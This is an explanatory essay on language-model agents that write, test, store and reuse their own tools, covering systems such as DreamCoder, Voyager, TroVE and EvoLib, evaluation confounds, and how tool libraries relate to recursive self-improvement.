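# How language-model agents improve by storing tools they write, and what this means for recursive self-improvement

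## Agents with fixed weights and a growing store of tools

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result, and chooses again. Some agents save programs they write while working and reuse them on later tasks, so they can improve without anyone retraining the model. Researchers connect this practice with the older idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's gains help it make further gains. Whether the connection holds depends on what the agent stores and what improves as a result.

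Suppose a librarian asks an agent to find out why a catalog program loses the language of some books. The records are in MARC, a file format for library catalogs, and some of the files are binary, so they are unreadable as text. The agent writes a short parser (a program that reads a file and extracts its fields), uses it to find the bug, and saves it with a name and a one-line description. A week later, a colleague asks the same agent how many records lack a publication date. The agent finds the parser in its store, runs it on the new files, and counts the records with no date.

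Agents already write tools during tasks and reuse saved tools on later ones. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote a MARC analyzer while working on a software issue whose test cases were MARC files. In *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an agent received an audio file with a spoken request to play some music, wrote a program to transcribe it, and saved the program. Later a different agent system, Claude Code, read the documentation and used the saved program to transcribe another recording. That recording contained a request for a spreadsheet, which Claude Code created with a second saved program.

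### The parts of an agent

A language model is a neural network whose weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same however many tasks the model works on. The context window is the text the model can take in at one time, including the request, the instructions and the results of earlier steps. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes the model as stateless, meaning that it carries nothing over from one run to the next. Anything the agent needs to remember between runs must therefore be stored outside the model.

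In the agent loop, a control program sends the context to the model, carries out the action in the model's reply, adds the result to the context and repeats until the task ends. This program is part of the harness, which some researchers call the "scaffold". The harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model that make it an agent.

A tool call is structured text in which the model names a function and supplies its arguments. In an example from *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a user asks about the weather. The model begins a sentence and outputs a call to check_weather, a server runs the function and returns "sunny", and the model finishes the sentence with that result in place of the call. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) breaks a tool into a name, documentation, a list of parameters and the executable function. The model chooses among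 tools by the descriptions in its context and does not need to read the code. This is one reason a stored tool can save effort. To use a two-hundred-line parser, the model may only have to read a one-line description and write a one-line call.

A compact notation comes from Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. They write the agent at step t as

A_t = (f, H_t)

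where f is the model, which stays fixed, and H_t is the harness, which changes. An evolver e (a model or procedure that writes updates to the harness) looks at the previous harness and at D_t, the record of what the agent attempted and what came of it, and proposes a change:

ΔH_t = e(H_{t-1}, D_t)

Applying the change to H_{t-1} gives H_t, and the agent goes on to its next tasks with the same f.

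Ren and colleagues divide the harness into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, so that H_t = (p_t, m_t, T_t, g_t). T_t usually includes developer-supplied tools that never change. In AgentFactory, these include web search, a command line, and the functions for creating and running new programs. The library, L_t, is the part of T_t that the agent adds to. In the librarian's case, L_0 is empty and L_1 contains one parser, while f, the prompts and the control logic are the same in both weeks. If the agent does better in the second week on equally hard tasks, with everything else held equal, the gain comes from the harness and is a fixed-weight improvement.

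The notation covers more than tools, and so does much of the research that uses it. In their own experiments, Lin and colleagues let skills, prompts and memories change but kept the tool interfaces fixed. A result about H_t therefore may not apply to L_t.

### What counts as a reusable tool

Wang and colleagues define a tool as a program outside the model that the model can use through a function interface, by generating the call and its arguments. A tool is reusable if the harness keeps it after the task for which the agent wrote it and the agent can call it on later tasks. A parser that the agent never calls again can still be reusable, but it cannot explain any gain in the agent's performance on those later tasks.

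Live-SWE-agent mostly writes scripts that disappear when the task ends, so later tasks cannot reuse them. The agent starts with only a command line, writes editors, search utilities and analyzers as it needs them, and reuses them mainly at later steps of the same issue, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out. Its prompt states that the tools need not be general. The formalism of Ren and colleagues places temporary material in an execution state, which is separate from the harness and which the system typically discards at the end of a task. Saving a script does not always make it reusable, either. The MARC analyzer imports a reader from the openlibrary package, so a saved copy would fail wherever that package is missing.

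A written checklist is not a tool, because nothing executes when the agent reads it. Suppose the agent saves a note instead of the parser: check whether the file is binary, read the leader, look in field 041 for the language. The note persists and may help as much as the parser would, but the model has to carry out each step itself every time, and can skip one. In the notation, the checklist belongs to p_t or m_t. A harness may deliver a checklist through a function call, much as AgentFactory has a built-in function that fetches the description of a skill. The function is then a tool, and the checklist is the text it returns.

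Researchers usually call packages that mix prose and code "skills", but the term is confusing. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) found it applied to executable code, natural-language lessons, packages built around a file named SKILL.md, trained adapters, memory traces and mere labels for a capability. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the SKILL.md format, requires a folder containing a SKILL.md file with metadata and instructions. A subfolder of scripts is optional. Scripts that the agent can call on later tasks are reusable tools, but instructions are not, so a package without scripts or other callable code contains no tool. Li similarly treats most SKILL.md packages as executable only if they include code or a similar resource.

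When an agent improves after receiving a package that contains both a script and instructions, the script, the instructions, or the combination may be responsible. The developers of SIGA, a system that revises the instructions, memory and skills around a fixed coding model, avoided this ambiguity in their main comparison by switching off skill calls. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* observes that the gain in that comparison is evidence for the value of the revised contents of the adapter (the layer between the model and the simulator it operates), but not for the value of new tools.

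A wrapper that calls another model counts as a tool. *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024) includes other language models among the many things a tool can connect to, and the scripts that AgentFactory saves can make their own model calls. Zhang and colleagues report that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 produced an average of 2,971 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task when it had saved scripts to call, against 7,022 for a standard agent that solved each task from scratch. But these figures cover only the model directing the work and leave out tokens used by the scripts' own model calls. "Fixed weights" refers only to f, so if the wrapper calls a model stronger than f, or if that model's supplier updates it, the agent may improve for reasons that have little to do with the stored code.

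By the same reasoning, a small network that the agent trained and saved, such as a classifier that separates damaged catalog records from sound ones, counts as a tool. Wang and colleagues note that a tool may run on a neural network as well as on ordinary symbolic code, provided that it has a programmatic interface. Training the classifier adds weights to the system but leaves f unchanged. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to the model itself, is not a tool in the sense used here, because loading it changes how the model responds. A gain from an adapter is therefore not a fixed-weight improvement.

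### Three claims about improvement

Accounts of self-improving agents often fail to distinguish three claims: that the agent solves more tasks, that it does so because of what it stored, and that it has become better at improving itself. Each claim needs its own comparison.

For the claim about solving more tasks, a before-and-after score is enough. Let J(f, H) be the score of an agent with model f and harness H on some set of tasks. Lin and colleagues measure the gain as

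J(f, H_T) − J(f, H_0)

that is, the score with the final harness minus the score with the initial one. A positive difference, if it is larger than chance variation, means that the later agent performs better on those tasks. It leaves the cause open.

"Solves more" can mean either that a system finds solutions more often or that it can solve a wider range of tasks. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes the two. Its experiment used explicit search procedures, with no language model, to repair small logic programs. When the search used the counterexamples from its failed attempts, the average number of checks before success fell from 1,094 to about 10, while the number of solvable problems stayed at 2,187. Permission to edit more parts of the program raised the number of solvable problems from 81 to 2,187, but also enlarged the search space. A stored parser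 is probably more like the better search than the wider permission. An agent that could write the parser once can usually write it again, so the saved copy saves time and avoids mistakes. It brings new tasks within reach mainly where the agent would otherwise run out of time, money or context.

Attributing a gain to stored tools requires comparing the agent with a copy that has the same budget of time or computation but an empty library. In Live-SWE-agent, Xia and colleagues prompted an agent running Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with fixed weights, to write its own tools. This raised the share of issues it solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, from 70.6% to 75.4%. Writing a tool can help with the current task, but this result is not evidence that storing tools helps with later ones, because the agent began each issue with only the command line.

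The claim that the agent has become better at improving itself is stronger still. A library can grow for years, and the agent may solve more tasks each year, even if the rule for writing and saving tools never changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) make this point about self-improving systems in general in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. An unchanging improver can produce a better final system, add to its gains round after round, and do so again when researchers rerun the whole process. To test whether an improver has become better, they propose giving the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing the systems that result. In the notation above, a later evolver e_1 has to turn the same H into a better harness than the earlier evolver e_0 does.

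Chen and colleagues examined 90 papers that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure. Although 23 of the 26 reported some related comparison, only 4 compared an earlier procedure with a later one from identical starting points and at a matched budget.

Stored tools could in principle raise the agent's capacity to improve. Ren and colleagues distinguish object-level skills, which act on the task, from meta-level skills, which act on the agent's own configuration. The MARC parser is an object-level tool because it only reads catalog records. A program that edits the agent's other tools, for instance to repair a broken parser, works at the meta-level. If the agent stores such a program, later improves it, and writes better tools with the new version than it would have with the old one, its means of improvement has improved.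 The program's presence in the library does not by itself establish this.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's gains make it better at producing further gains. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this definition to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2001 and 2007 defined RSI by growth in the capacity to improve, not just in task performance. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a system achieves a recursive gain if it helps build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less effort, or for which the same resources and information yield a bigger one. RSI requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

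Definitions vary, both in what has to change and in how much people may still do. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, require that the system revise the very mechanism that governs its future learning, and then reuse the revised mechanism. They allow for human approval along the way. Their illustration is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches:

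- The agent may add an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first. This changes how it does its tasks.
- It may revise the rule by which it selects examples for training, so that more of them involve missed tests. This changes how it learns.
- It may revise the procedure that produces such selection rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules, and use the new procedure from then on.

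Pu and colleagues count only the revision of the rule-making procedure as recursive. Saving a file parser is closest to the added instruction, since both change how the agent carries out tasks but not how it learns. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats systems as precursors to recursive self-improvement if their outer rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes remain largely fixed.

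Other definitions cover AI development as a whole. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines RSI as the process in which AI helps advance its own research and development, producing better AI systems that advance it further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an arrangement of AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computers that could improve recursively without any single AI rewriting its own code.

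The AI company Anthropic defines RSI more strictly in *When AI builds itself*, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company says AI has not yet reached this point. A tool library could not meet this condition merely by growing, because building a successor model means producing a new f, and a tool library leaves f unchanged. Under the broader definition, a library could still qualify if its tools made the agent better at producing further improvements and those improvements did the same in turn.

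## How agents write, check, store and find tools

A tool library grows through a repeated cycle. An agent meets a task that no stored tool covers, writes some code, tests it and decides whether to keep it. If so, the agent stores the code under a description that it can search for on later tasks. It may also revise the tool or merge it with a similar one. The librarian's agent went through most of this cycle with its MARC parser. Throughout, it had only indirect and possibly misleading evidence that the parser was correct or would be needed again, such as the fact that the code ran and led it to the bug.

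### Why a library can shorten the search

Suppose an agent has 10 basic actions, and a task takes 12 steps in the right order. There are 10^12 (a trillion) sequences of that length. If the agent also has three tools that each carry out four of the steps, it has 13 options at each point, and a solution that calls the three tools in turn is one of 13^3 = 2,197 three-call sequences.

A library shrinks the search most when it holds the right tools and few others. If it holds 1,000 tools, including the same three useful ones, the solution is one of 1,010^3 sequences, or about 10^9. That is about a thousandth as many as with no library, but over 400,000 times as many as with the library of three. These figures are illustrative and assume that the agent tries sequences blindly. A language model tries likely sequences first, so the real reduction is smaller and harder to calculate, but a large library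 still gives the model more tools to confuse with one another.

The idea is older than tool-writing language models. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that learns to solve problems by searching for short programs. They put the difficulty of the search at roughly

breadth^depth

where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of functions that are likely candidates at each point. Adding functions to the library reduces the depth and increases the breadth.

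DreamCoder cycles through three phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks. In the abstraction phase, it looks for code that several solutions share and adds it to the library as a new function. In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a task will need, using past tasks and new ones it generates by combining library functions at random. The network limits how broad the search becomes as the library grows.

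The abstraction phase treats the choice of functions as a problem of compression. In simplified form, it looks for the library L with the smallest value of

length(L) + Σ length(solution to task x, rewritten using L)

where the sum runs over the solved tasks. A new function makes the library longer, so adding it is worthwhile only if it shortens the solutions by more than that. The shared code may not be visible at first. In one example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. DreamCoder searches about 10^14 equivalent ways of rewriting such programs and finds the part they have in common, a function that applies any given operation to each element of a list. Programmers know this function as "map".

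Functions learned in one round become parts of functions learned in the next. DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then to find its largest element, then to find its nth largest, and it used that last function to sort the list. The sorting program takes five function calls with the learned library, and the system found it in less than 10 minutes. In the starting language it takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

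DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems within 10 minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. The library was only partly responsible for this improvement. In tests across several domains, the full system solved more new tasks than versions that lacked either library learning or the neural network. DreamCoder trains that network, so it did not achieve these gains with fixed weights.

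### Language models as tool writers

Large language models made it possible to drop both the exhaustive search and the training. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into increasingly advanced items. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's current situation, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program to carry it out. The program runs in the game, and GPT-4 receives any error messages and feedback such as a list of missing materials. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. If it has, Voyager stores the program in its library. If not, GPT-4 revises the program, and after four unsuccessful rounds Voyager moves on to another task.

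Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. This is weak evidence that the library helped, because those agents also lacked Voyager's method of choosing tasks. A better comparison is between Voyager with and without the library. The two versions were about equal on early goals. The full system took 6 rounds to make wooden tools and 11 to make stone tools, while the version without the library took 7 and 9. Iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. Only the full system made diamond tools, in one run out of three.

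Wang, Xie and colleagues then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and had it attempt four new tasks three times each. With its old library, it completed all 12 attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without a library, it completed 11, averaging 26 to 36 rounds. The library mostly saved time on tasks that GPT-4 could do anyway. These counts exclude the rounds the agent had spent building the library. AutoGPT, a different agent, completed 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's library and none of 12 without it.

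In Voyager, the same model writes and uses the tools. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divided the work between an expensive model and a cheap one. GPT-4 received three worked examples of a type of problem and wrote a Python function to solve them. It then turned three more examples into tests of the function, and packaged the function with demonstrations of how to translate a question into a function call. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which at the time cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, used the package to answer 240 new questions of the same type.

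GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 100% at scheduling meetings, from 20.4% to 92.2% at completing sequences of brackets, and from 66.4% to 79.7% at putting five objects in order from a set of clues. GPT-4 gained less, and its own tool lowered its accuracy on the ordering task from 88.8% to 86.6%.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning would do as well as code. They replaced the function with reasoning steps written by GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the ordering task was 36.8%. The function helped because it searched through the possible orders, so GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to translate the clues into arguments. In the notation of the previous section, f was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the evolver e was GPT-4. This was a fixed-weight improvement, but it came from a stronger model's code.

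Both systems need some way to judge whether a tool works. Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, tried to do without correct answers or a separate judge. Their method takes a stream of questions and has a model write 15 candidate programs for each:

- Five programs use functions imported from the library.
- Five create a new function and use it.
- Five skip the library and use only built-in functions.

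TroVE runs all 15 programs and discards those that crash. It then finds the most common answer and picks the program with the fewest operations among those that gave it. If that program contains a new function, TroVE adds the function to the library.

Every 200 questions, TroVE removes functions with fewer than ½ log10(n) uses, where n is the number of questions so far. The threshold is about 1.15 at 200 questions and doesn't reach 2 until 10,000. Until then, each trimming removes the functions with fewer than two recorded uses.

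The resulting libraries are small. On 5,376 word problems about tables, TroVE kept 10 functions and answered 47% correctly with the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama, against 43% with built-in functions alone. A method that wrote a new function for each question, without sharing functions between questions, produced 3,175 functions and answered 36% correctly. These figures come from the best of five runs, so a typical run would probably score lower. TroVE's programs were also easier for people to check. Six evaluators judged its solutions in an average of 17.5 seconds with 87% accuracy, compared with 25.5 seconds and 77% for programs that used only built-in functions. It is doubtful that reuse explains the gains in TroVE's accuracy, since Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted only three successful reuses in 3,201 mathematics questions.

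### What the agent can know at each step

An agent usually decides it needs a new tool when a search of its library fails. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes a system for scientific problems that writes a tool whenever this happens. Cai and colleagues gave the decision to a cheap model called the dispatcher. It chose the right existing tool about 95% of the time and correctly identified whether a task needed a new one about 96% of the time. But the task types, such as sorting words and scheduling meetings, were easy to tell apart. A search can also fail because the tool exists but is poorly described, in which case the agent writes a duplicate. TroVE avoids the decision by trying all three modes on every question. Results were much worse when Wang, Neubig and Fried let the model choose a mode.

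An agent writes code from one task or a few examples, so the code may fit only those. This was the main reason GPT-3.5 Turbo failed as a tool maker on Cai and colleagues' harder tasks, where none of its attempts produced a valid tool. Voyager prompts GPT-4 to make each function generic and reusable. The system in *Beyond Static Tools* breaks larger programs into small functions before storing them, because a later problem may need only one part.

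Signals are easiest to misread during testing. The weakest evidence that a tool works is that it runs without error. If the librarian's parser returned the year someone cataloged a book instead of the year it was published, it would still run, and most of its answers would look plausible. Completing a task with the tool is better evidence, but the parser could still fail on the next file. For example, the agent may have used it to find a bug in the language field without ever checking the dates.

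*Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tested agents' tools separately from their answers to tasks. The agents, based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, worked through sessions of 11 tasks. Some tasks called for a new tool, some for reusing an earlier one, and others tested unusual inputs. The agents wrote 222 tools that were saved and then tested on five or six hidden inputs for their intended capability. Of these, 215 got every hidden input wrong. Reference tools written by people passed all the hidden tests, so the tests were not at fault. The agents' tools ran without errors, and the checks during the session missed the failures because they scored the answers to tasks, not the tools.

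This 97% failure rate is probably much higher than a careful system would produce. The agents completed only about a third of the tasks that the researchers could score, so many of the tools may have come from failed attempts. One of the three tool-writing methods also stored new functions without validating or repairing them. Still, the experiment shows that a library can fill with faulty code without a detectable effect on task scores, since agents that wrote tools and agents that did not had scores too close to tell apart.

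Tests that target the tool directly should help, but an agent often has to write these tests itself. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), only 35–51% of the tests one model wrote for a set of programming problems were valid. If a model derives its tests from the code, it may copy the code's mistakes into them, so wrong behavior passes. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, treats this agreement between tests and faulty code as a central unsolved problem. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) warns against taking a passed test suite as proof of correctness and notes that writing a correct specification still requires a person.

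Cai and colleagues had an advantage here, because their tests used examples with known answers. But when a test failed, GPT-4 could change only how the test called the function, not the function itself. GPT-4 used the error messages to correct a mistake only twice in 60 trials, and the tests were mainly useful as demonstrations for the cheaper model.

Where no test exists, the agent can either ask a model to judge the result or make several attempts and check whether they agree. Voyager found 73% fewer items without its judge. The judge still made mistakes, such as failing to recognize that spider string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider. Such errors lead the agent to discard working programs or, when the judge wrongly reports success, to store broken ones. Agreement can fail too, because 15 programs from the same model may all be based on the same misreading of a question.

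Systems often decide whether to keep a tool by how much the agent uses it. TroVE removes little-used functions at regular intervals, and the system in *Beyond Static Tools* does so when its library exceeds a set capacity. Frequent use suggests demand but does not show that the tool works. In one of Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's groups, 18 calls to existing tools, some supplied by the researchers, coincided with a completed task and 36 with a failed one. *LAGO* (2026), which describes an agent with a library of reusable procedures called options, reports that 79–86% of the options in use came from the library. It notes that this figure measures retrieval, not whether the retrieved content helped. Deleting little-used tools can also remove valuable ones, such as a tool for a rare file format that saves hours once a year.

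An agent needs an index to find the tools it has stored. Voyager's index uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. GPT-3.5 writes a description of each new program, and Voyager indexes the program by the embedding of that description. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for how to solve it. Voyager embeds this suggestion together with the latest feedback from the game, then puts the five programs whose descriptions match most closely into GPT-4's prompt.

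This search matches descriptions of the code, not its behavior, so a faulty parser with a good description will rank above a working one with a vague description. Showing the model every tool would avoid the search, but this becomes expensive and makes the choice harder as the number of tools grows. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model that saw all the tools chose the right one 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% from 640. The main cause of this drop is probably what the other descriptions say, not how long they are. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) reports that agents largely recovered their ability to load the right skill when placeholders replaced the descriptions of irrelevant ones. Similarly, *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) identifies skills that are easy to confuse as the main reason selection gets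 worse.

Revising and merging tools limits the number of near-duplicates. In one run, LAGO's library started with 123 options, fell to about 80 after duplicates were removed, and held 86 after 150 tasks. Yunjue Agent groups similar tools after each batch of tasks and merges them (*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (2026)). Agents usually judge whether tools are duplicates by how similar they look, but two date parsers can look alike and treat a missing year differently. Revising a tool can also break other programs that rely on the old version. *DexAgent* (2026) describes a system for controlling robot hands that avoids this by keeping the original function and storing the revision as a separate copy, although this makes the library larger and adds more similar entries. DexAgent also stores the functions it uses to check other tools in simulation, so an error in one of these functions could affect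 every tool the agent later tests with it.

### EvoLib: weighting and merging entries

EvoLib, a system from Microsoft researchers, keeps a library of entries, tries to estimate how much each one helps, and uses the estimates to decide which ones the model sees. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of entries, "skills" and "insights". Insights are written advice, such as a reminder to scale the data before a certain statistical procedure. For programming problems, a skill is a function taken from a solution; for mathematics, it is a sub-problem with its solution; and for tasks in simulated environments, it is a written workflow. Only the functions are executable code. EvoLib places them in the prompt, where the model can adapt them for its new program, so they may serve as examples as well as tools.

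For each problem, EvoLib samples up to 10 skills and 10 insights from the library, favoring those with higher weights. The model writes several solutions (three for programming problems), using a separate sample for each. It then scores them without access to the correct answers. A program's score is the share of model-written tests that it passes. EvoLib extracts new skills and insights from the best solution and updates the weights.

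The weight of a skill has two parts. The first, Information Gain (IG), compares solutions that contain the skill with all the solutions to the same problem:

IG = log(average score of solutions containing the skill) − log(average score of all solutions)

The second, Future Information Gain, applies to entries that were already in the library. It compares solutions for which the model had the entry in its prompt with solutions for which it did not:

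Future IG = log(average score with the entry) − log(average score without it)

Suppose three solutions to a problem score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, an average of 0.6. A new function that appears only in the best solution has an IG of log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41 using natural logarithms. Suppose an older function was in the prompt for the first two solutions but not the third. Its Future IG is log(0.75/0.3), or about 0.92. A skill's weight is its highest IG on any problem plus its average Future IG across all the problems on which EvoLib has tried it. An insight's weight is only its average Future IG.

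Neither number proves that an entry caused a better score. IG gives the same credit to every function in a successful program, including any that contributed nothing. Future IG is closer to an experiment, because chance partly determines which entries the model sees, but with three solutions a single lucky one can dominate the result. Averaging over many problems reduces this noise. The name "Future IG" is also somewhat misleading, because the formula measures the score on the current problem, while Xu and colleagues interpret it as an entry's contribution to useful later entries. A high value therefore indicates that the entry helps the agent solve problems, but it is little direct evidence that the entry helps the agent build a better library.

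When EvoLib extracts a new entry, it uses embeddings to find the most similar existing entry of the same kind. If the similarity is at least 0.8, the model decides whether the two do much the same thing and, if so, merges them. In one case, the library had a function that checked whether a data table had enough columns, and a new function checked whether given columns contained enough different values. The model merged them into one function with optional arguments for both checks.

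The merged function is more general, but it takes its arguments in a different form from either original, so a program that called one of the old functions by name would no longer work. This matters little in EvoLib, where the model reads the code again each time, but it would be a problem in a library whose tools call one another. EvoLib also has no separate step for testing merged functions, so if a merge introduces an error, the agent learns of it only indirectly, when later solutions score badly.

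Xu and colleagues compared EvoLib with other methods using the same number of tokens, counting each output token as four input tokens. These included Best-of-N, in which the model writes many independent solutions and submits the one it scores highest, and several systems that store written experience. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | What a skill is | Model alone | Best other method | EvoLib |
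|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench Hard (practical programming) | Function | 29.7 | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| LiveCodeBench Hard (competitive programming) | Function | 58.8 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | Sub-problem and solution | 57.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | Written workflow | 53.3 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | Written workflow | 62.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |

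Best-of-N, which has no library, achieved most of EvoLib's improvement over the model alone on BigCodeBench. EvoLib beat the best other method by 3.6 percentage points there and matched it on LiveCodeBench. Its largest advantage, 7.8 points, was on planning puzzles, where the library held only text. These results are good evidence that a well-managed store of experience can help, but weaker evidence that storing executable tools does.

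In further tests on BigCodeBench, EvoLib did worse when it had only skills or only insights, when each problem had its own library instead of a shared one, and when it didn't merge entries. After 5,000 rounds, the library had fewer than 2,000 entries with merging and more than 4,000 without.

EvoLib achieved these results on BigCodeBench even though the model's own tests were unreliable. Only 43.8% of the programs that passed were correct, and the tests accepted only 22.9% of the correct programs. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains despite this noise to the averaging of Future IG. But when a weaker model wrote the tests, EvoLib's score fell to 35.4%, and its lead over Best-of-N with the same tests shrank to 1.6 points. They acknowledge that the method depends on the model's judgments being more informative than noisy, which is most likely where checking a solution is easier than finding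 one.

### When a tool pays for itself

Managing a library has a cost. On BigCodeBench, a third of EvoLib's 22,487 model calls went to scoring solutions, extracting entries and merging them, rather than to solving problems. A simple model shows when such spending is worthwhile. Let C be the cost of making a tool, s the saving each time the agent uses it, p the share of tasks on which the agent uses it, and r the overhead that the tool adds to every task, whether the agent uses it or not. After N tasks the net saving is

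N(ps − r) − C

The tool therefore breaks even after

N = C / (ps − r)

tasks, provided that ps is greater than r. If it is not, the tool never pays for itself.

Suppose a tool costs $2 to write and test, saves 20 cents per use and adds half a cent to the cost of every task. If the agent uses it on one task in ten, it saves an average of 2 cents per task, or 1.5 cents after the overhead, and breaks even after about 133 tasks. If the agent uses it on one task in fifty, the average saving is only 0.4 cents per task, which is less than the overhead, so the tool loses money however long the agent keeps it. The tool can recover its cost only if the agent uses it on more than one task in forty.

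An overhead of half a cent is plausible when the agent loads all its tools at the start of each task. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a case in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 each. At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens, 950 tokens cost just under half a cent. *Toollery* (2026) proposes retrieving only the relevant tools, which can reduce this overhead. If r fell to a tenth of a cent in the example, the tool that the agent uses on one task in fifty would break even after about 667 tasks. But retrieval sometimes misses the right tool, which lowers p.

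The arrangement of Cai and colleagues does well in this model. Each tool served a whole class of similar questions, so p was close to 1 within that class, and s was the price difference between a GPT-4 call and a GPT-3.5 Turbo call. An agent that handles varied requests has a harder decision, because it must pay C before it knows p. It also pays for tools that it never uses again. If it regularly uses only one tool in four, that tool has to recover $8 instead of $2, which takes about 533 tasks in the first example.

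Errors reduce s, the saving per use. Suppose that one use in twenty of the $2 tool gives a wrong result, and that each wrong result costs $3 to find and correct. Errors then cost an average of $0.15 per use, so s falls from $0.20 to $0.05. Even if the agent uses the tool on one task in ten, the saving per task is half a cent, which equals the overhead. The agent could use the tool for years without recovering the cost of writing it, even though a count of uses would make it look like one of the library's most valuable tools.

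## Do stored tools help, or only extra attempts?

Agents with tool libraries often score higher than agents without them, but the tools may not be the reason. An agent with a library may also make more attempts at each task, use more computation on each attempt, or have seen the tasks before. When researchers controlled for these differences in tests of two well-known systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, little or none of the benefit remained. The evidence is stronger that agents benefit from writing tools for the task at hand, and from using tools and instructions that people have prepared.

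### Other reasons a score can rise

Suppose the librarian's agent completes 40% of its tasks in its first month and 55% in its second, while its library grows from zero to 50 tools. At least five things other than the tools could cause such a rise, and each needs its own control.

| Cause | How it raises the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | The agent tries each task several times and submits its best or most common answer | Give an agent without a library the same number of attempts |
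| Larger budget | Each attempt uses more tokens, model calls or time | Match the total cost, including the cost of building the library |
| Familiar tasks | Later tasks repeat earlier ones | Test on new tasks |
| Leaked information | A stored item contains an answer or a detail of how the grader works | Inspect the library, and give the other agent the same information |
| Luck | The agent happens to do well in a small number of runs | Repeat the runs, and use separate runs to choose tools and to measure their benefit |

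Extra attempts can have a large effect. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt and can recognize a correct solution, its chance of success within n attempts is

1 − 0.8^n

If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 67% in five attempts and about 96% in 15. The gain from extra attempts is smaller if the agent has to guess which of its answers is right, but it can still exceed the gains that researchers report for tool libraries.

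Researchers can also examine the library's role directly by counting how often the agent uses a stored item on a later task, or by blocking reuse and leaving everything else the same. A high count does not prove that the tools helped, but if the count is near zero, the tools can hardly explain the agent's later successes.

### How often agents reuse what they store

LEGO-Prover turns written mathematical proofs into Isabelle, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. One part of the system, the prover, writes the proofs. Another, the evolver, writes and revises lemmas, smaller results that a proof can build on, and saves them for later problems. A proof can reuse a stored lemma much as a program can reuse a stored function.

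In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched LEGO-Prover's published logs for lemmas that appeared in more than one proof. The system had saved over 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them were in the prover's prompt when it solved a problem. One lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. Matching lemmas by name, which allows for small edits, raised the number in two proofs to six.

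A lemma could still help as an example, even if the prover never copies it. To test this, the researchers gave each problem its own library, so that nothing could pass from one problem to another. This version solved only one problem fewer than the original. However, the test covered only 12 problems in two trials, which put the shared library at a disadvantage because so few problems offer little chance to share lemmas. The researchers suspect that LEGO-Prover benefits mainly from correcting itself, because the evolver tries again to prove lemmas that failed.

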